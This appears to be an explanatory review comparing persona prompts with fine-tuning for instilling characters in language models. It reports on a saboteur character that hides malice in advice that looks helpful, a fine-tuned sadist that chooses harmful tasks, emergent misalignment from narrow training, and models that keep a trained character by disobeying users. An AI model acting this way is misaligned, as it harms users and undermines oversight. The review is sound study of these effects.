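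On identity, the full system prompt matched or exceeded plain fine-tuning on every measure, both for Voldemort and for a second character, Stalin. On behaviour, plain fine-tuning produced more harmful answers on some of the value tests, but it fell between the two system prompts on the overall scale. The full prompt differs from the short one mainly by telling the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer every question in character. Three rewordings that kept such an instruction gave value drift between 0.56 and 0.66. Whether the prompted Voldemort behaves worse than the trained one therefore depends on an explicit order to act in character, which suggests that obedience accounts for much of the prompt's advantage.

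The ranking also depends on how much training the fine-tuned versions received. Berczi and colleagues note that their confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs, so another run might have produced a Voldemort with a higher or lower depth score. A longer run on other data could have changed the result more. The scores seem fairly reliable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same versions, depth changed by at most 0.01 and the order of the methods stayed the same.

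Training doesn't always change behaviour more than a prompt does. Berczi and colleagues also tested a model that the UK AI Security Institute had fine-tuned in a study of misbehaviour. They added a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor in all eight samples and described itself as an AI that exposes threats to the AI community, but it refused all 40 harmful requests. Its behaviour in these tests remained close to the default Assistant's.

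The gated version shows that a trained preference need not be permanent either. Its depth was 0.59 with the tags and near zero without them, using the same weights. A developer could presumably train a model to love cheese only when a certain tag appears, and the preference would then switch on and off much as it does with a persona prompt. Unlike a persona prompt, the tag contains no information about cheese, so the content of the preference has to come from the weights.

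These scores measure identity and harmful behaviour, not choices between ordinary tasks. They show that two versions of a character can give the same name but act differently, so a test of resemblance should compare whole rankings of tasks. With *Personascope*'s models, that would mean fitting utilities separately to the task choices of the prompted and the fine-tuned Voldemort, then correlating the two sets of utilities.

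### What happens when a user asks the model to stop?

Maiya and colleagues reasoned that a trait that is more than role-play should survive a request to stop role-playing. They added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to 500 user prompts. A classifier trained to tell the eleven characters apart then labeled each reply with a character. A correct label meant that the character had survived the instruction.

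Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Character-trained models kept their characters best on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained in only the first.

A commenter on the *Personascope* post cites this result as a reason to doubt that a system prompt can shape a model as deeply as fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues put GPT-4.1 under similar pressure. In one question, they asked the model to step out of any character and say who it is, "Speaking as the language model you actually are". The model prompted to be Voldemort resisted such questions at least as well as the one fine-tuned to be him. The studies seem to disagree, but they made quite different comparisons.

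| | Berczi and colleagues | Maiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models both prompted and trained | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Characters | Voldemort and Stalin | Eleven styles and sets of values |
| Prompt | Two sentences, with an order to stay in character | About ten statements, presented as the assistant's goals and identity |
| Training | Plain or gated fine-tuning | Preference training, then training on the model's own writing |
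| Pressure | Questions about who the model really is | Instructions to drop the role or style |
| Measure | Whether the model claims to be the character | Whether the reply sounds like the character |

The commenter asks whether size alone explains the disagreement, since a model with 70 billion parameters may follow a system prompt much better than one with 8 billion. One result fits this explanation, as Llama-3.3-70B reached a depth of 0.96 with a system prompt. However, Berczi and colleagues did not fine-tune that model, so they can compare system prompts with fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1.

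Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of prompt gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a depth of only 0.35. Claude rarely refused to answer the identity questions, but it mostly kept speaking as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training probably suppresses other personas. If so, their study also supports Maiya and colleagues' conclusion, because a trained character persisted despite an instruction to replace it. How strong a prompted character seems therefore depends partly on how firmly the developers trained the default one.

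The strength of the training also matters. For each character and model, Maiya and colleagues trained on about 6 million tokens in the first stage and 8 million in the second, aiming to change what the model treats as its normal behaviour. Berczi and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as narrow. This weaker training may explain why prompting outperformed fine-tuning in their study but did worse than training in Maiya and colleagues' study.

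The idea of robustness that both studies use is also problematic, because a prompted model under pressure has to reconcile conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. GPT-4.1's system prompt told it to answer all later questions in character, so it may have stayed in character simply because it was obeying the developer. The prompts for the smaller models described a character but gave no such order, so these models may have dropped the character to obey the user.

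The character-trained models had no system prompt to obey, so their persistence is better evidence of a changed default. But it can also be a failure to do as the user asked. One of the eight instructions was "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY, without adopting any particular style." A model that remains sarcastic after this has kept its trained style by disobeying the user. The fairest instructions ask the model to respond in whatever way feels most like itself, because a model with a new default can comply and still keep its character. Reporting the results for these separately from those for the demands for neutrality would show whether training had changed the default or had made the model worse at changing its style.

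Another test by Maiya and colleagues avoids the problem. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. No one asked the trained model to drop the character, but it could imitate the ordinary assistant in the first reply. The table shows the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) for recognising the character in the second reply.

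| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The researchers did not include prompted models. The same experiment would be a good test for them, because a model that tends to stay consistent with the conversation would have to follow either its prompt or its apparent earlier behaviour.

### Does a probe trained on the Assistant work for trained characters?

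A preference that is easier to remove could still use the same internal representation. Gilg and colleagues tested this with the models that Maiya and colleagues had released. They measured the utilities of the original Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 tasks and trained a probe on its activations. Then they applied the probe to eleven versions of the model that had a character trained into the weights and no persona prompt. As with the prompted characters on Gemma, the baseline was the correlation between the character's utilities and those of the original model.

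The probe beat this baseline for all eleven. The saboteur is the most informative case because its utilities correlated slightly negatively with the original model's (−0.14), while the probe's predictions correlated with the saboteur's utilities at 0.25. This gain of 0.39 is about the same as for the prompted Damien Kross on Gemma.

The researchers tried five layers and used the best one for each character, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. This could matter for characters that barely differ from the Assistant, where a small gain beats the baseline, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.39.

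The result on Qwen-3.5-122B was very different. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned this model to be a sadist, which clearly changed its choices. Given a harmful and a harmless task, it picked the harmful one 78% of the time. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the original model's. But the probe trained on the default Assistant scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist scored 0.05 when predicting the Assistant's.

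Noisy measurements can't explain these figures. When trained and tested on the same character, the probes reached correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. Even if noise caused all of that difference, it would reduce correlations by only about a quarter, so a true transfer of 0.4 would appear as about 0.3.

The two experiments differed in many other ways, any of which could have contributed to the result.

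| | Saboteur | Sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model |
| Training | Two stages, with millions of tokens | One pass through 1,485 examples |
| Character | Hides malice in advice that looks helpful | Openly enjoys cruelty |
| Persona prompt during the test | None | The sadist prompt |
| Layer | Best of five | Layer 38 |
| Correlation with the Assistant's utilities | −0.14 | Not reported |
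| Correlation with the probe's predictions | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Gilg and colleagues suggest that model size may be responsible. A small model might have to use one representation for the preferences of many characters, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, induced and trained preferences would have less in common in the largest models than results on small models suggest.

The training data are another possible explanation. Half of the sadist's training examples were replies in a sadist's voice, and the other half were bad medical and financial advice, which the researchers included to keep the model coherent. Only some of the sadistic examples included the persona prompt, so that the character would also appear without it. This mixture may have taught the model several things, such as a taste for cruelty, a habit of giving bad advice and a greater willingness to comply.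 If so, a direction that tracked only preference might miss much of the effect on the model's choices.

The missing baseline makes the comparison harder still. The sadist favoured harmful requests and put mathematics last, roughly the reverse of the Assistant's order, so its utilities may have been strongly negatively correlated with the Assistant's. If the correlation was −0.5, a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences would score about −0.5, and the actual score of −0.10 would be a gain of 0.4, as large as on the smaller models. If the correlation was −0.1, there was no gain. The near-zero scores show that the probe is useless for predicting this sadist's choices, but without the baseline they don't show that the two characters share no representation.

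The sadist also had its persona prompt during the test, so the experiment measured the combined effect of training and prompting. Gilg and colleagues contrast its results with the correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 that they describe as typical for prompted characters, but those come from Gemma, whereas the sadist is a fine-tuned Qwen. A better comparison would be the original Qwen with the same sadist prompt. The Damien Kross prompt narrowed the gap between harmful and benign requests on Qwen without reversing it, which suggests that the probe might do badly there too. If it did, the cause would be the model or the character, but if the probe failed only after fine-tuning, the cause would probably be that the preferences were trained rather than prompted.

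### Directions found by prompting

Persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, provide some evidence that prompting and training affect the same parts of a model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil or sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers need only a plain description of the trait to extract one. They use the description to produce activations in which the trait is present, then look for the direction that distinguishes these from ordinary activations.

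Researchers can then use the vector to monitor a model. The component of its activations along the vector, measured at the last token of the prompt, predicts how strongly the next reply will show the trait. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to follow changes during fine-tuning. If $\bar{x}_0$ and $\bar{x}_1$ are a model's average activations on the same prompts before and after training, and $\hat{v}$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, a natural measure of the change is

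$$\Delta = \hat{v} \cdot (\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0).$$

Suppose researchers find a direction for sycophancy by telling a model to flatter, then fine-tune the model on ordinary conversations without any such prompt. If $\Delta$ goes up and the model becomes more sycophantic, then a direction found with an instruction can be used to measure a change made by training. This would be hard to explain if instructed and trained sycophancy had nothing in common.

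However, a vector for sycophancy might track flattering language without tracking any preference for flattery, and it may miss some of what training changes. Maiya and colleagues put each character's statements in a model's prompt, derived a steering vector from its replies, and compared steering with training. Steering preserved the character under pressure much better than prompting did on Llama and Gemma, but poorly on Qwen. The steered replies were also less coherent than the trained model's, which a judge preferred in 78% of comparisons on Llama, 94% on Qwen and 82% on Gemma. The steered sarcastic character, for example, produced long strings of hyphenated exaggerations in capital letters.

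A direction found by prompting can therefore capture part of a trained character without capturing all of it. Similarly, the probes on the smaller models capture only part of another character's preferences.

### From a prompt into the weights

Through subliminal learning, a preference that one model was instructed to have can become a trained preference in another. In this phenomenon, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model acquires a trait by training on data from a teacher model that has it, even though the data don't express the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives the example of a teacher prompted to love owls.

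If $S_t$ is the system prompt that induces the trait, the teacher's output follows the distribution $p(\cdot \mid S_t, x)$, where $x$ is the rest of the input. The student sees $x$ without $S_t$ and learns to produce similar output, so its weights $\theta'$ come to satisfy

$$p_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(y \mid S_t, x)$$

for the inputs in the training data, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that the two models had in common at the start. It is no surprise that the student matches the teacher on these inputs. The surprise is that the match extends to questions about owls, which were not among them.

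The student learns the trait only if it has the same base model as the teacher. Ordinary teaching doesn't require this. In Maiya and colleagues' first stage, for example, the teacher was a different model from the student, but its answers displayed the character openly. When the data don't express the trait, learning it must depend on details that the two models share. One possible explanation is that the instruction slightly changes many features of the teacher's output, and an identical model can reproduce all these changes most easily by acquiring the preference behind them.

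A student that mentions owls more often may have become sensitive to the topic without coming to like owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* calls this a weaker form of subliminal learning and tests for it with teachers that think about the subject without a preference and teachers that hate it. These controls serve the same purpose as comparing "You adore cheese" with "You hate cheese". The preference itself has passed from teacher to student only if the owl-loving teacher's student favours owls more than the other two teachers' students do.

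Subliminal learning is evidence that an instruction affects a model's output well beyond the subject it names, and that training can turn this effect into a lasting preference. It doesn't show that the student represents the preference the same way the teacher did. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the teacher with its prompt, then applying the probe to the student without a prompt. Since the two models start from the same weights and have the same preference, this would be a cleaner comparison of instructed and trained preferences than the one on Qwen.

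### Trained preferences can spread

Training a model to have a particular taste can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about music, architecture and other matters of taste. Each answer expressed an unpopular preference, and none of the prompts used to generate the data mentioned harm. After training, 15.9% of the model's answers to a standard set of unrelated questions were misaligned, for example by expressing malicious aims or giving dangerous advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misalignment that results from narrow training.

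A model trained on unpopular tastes gave notably more misaligned answers than a control model trained on popular tastes expressed in the same contexts and with the same force. Unpopular tastes still led to misaligned answers when the model expressed them mildly or explained them at length, and the results also held on Qwen2.5-32B. Woodruff concludes that the preferences cause misalignment because they are unpopular. The idea for the experiment came from the observation that models already misaligned by other training tended to have unpopular tastes.

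Readers of the study disagreed about what the model had learned. One suggested that people who name a widely disliked band with a smirk are trying to provoke, and that the training makes such a character more likely. The same tastes expressed with embarrassment might then be harmless. Another asked whether the model had become evil or had merely learned to say unpopular things, many of which are also objectionable. A reply pointed out that some test questions ask for practical advice, such as how to clear a jammed pistol, and that dangerous answers to these are counted as misaligned. Such advice is hard to describe as an unpopular opinion. Another commenter fine-tuned a model on harmless scatological answers and reported misalignment there too, which suggests that unpopular taste is not the only trigger.

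*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why the effects of narrow training spread. A model can learn the narrow behaviour in its training data without becoming harmful elsewhere, but becoming harmful in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Training gradually adjusts the weights to fit the data, so it tends to find the general solution. A persona prompt doesn't involve this search, and a model can apply "You love unpopular music" to music alone. The biography experiment by Gilg and colleagues is consistent with this, because changing one interest usually shifted preference for the matching task more than for any of the other 49.

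That is not enough to conclude that instructed preferences don't spread. The interests in the biographies were harmless, and the short Voldemort prompt changed GPT-4.1's answers to moral questions without mentioning morality. Berczi and colleagues had earlier found that examples in a prompt can alter a model's answers to value-laden questions without changing its weights. A direct test would put Woodruff's unpopular tastes into a system prompt and ask GPT-4.1 the same unrelated questions. If the rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero, training would be causing the spread. If it rose towards 15.9%, the tastes themselves would suggest an unpleasant character, however the model acquired them.

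### Can the model describe the preference?

A model prompted with "You adore cheese" can report that it likes cheese by repeating the prompt, but it has no such text to repeat when a preference comes from training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still describe trained preferences. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to always take the riskier option in questions such as whether to take $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and another to always take the safer option. The training data did not include words such as "risk" and "safe".

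The researchers then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The risk-seeking model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The cautious model always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without the training most often answered "balanced" (34%) or "cautious" (29%). The difference between the trained models also appeared on other questions and in Llama-3.1-70B. For one of these questions, the researchers told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, and then asked what photosynthesis is.

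These reports are more informative than a prompted model's, because the trained model had no example of its behaviour in its prompt and had to rely on what it had learned in training. They also contrast with the results of Han and colleagues, who induced an agreeable persona that changed models' self-reports but had no clear effect on their sycophancy. In the risk experiment, training changed the model's choices, and the model could then describe them accurately without further training.

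The trained model also applied the description to other people. When Betley and colleagues asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, it tended to call her risk-seeking, though less strongly than it did itself. It had apparently learned partly that risky answers are correct, whoever the question is about. Betley and colleagues almost eliminated the problem by adding training examples in which other people made the choices GPT-4o usually makes. This worked even for people who did not appear in the examples. The prompt "You love risk" makes clear whose preference it is, so a prompted model has less reason to make the same mistake about Lucy.
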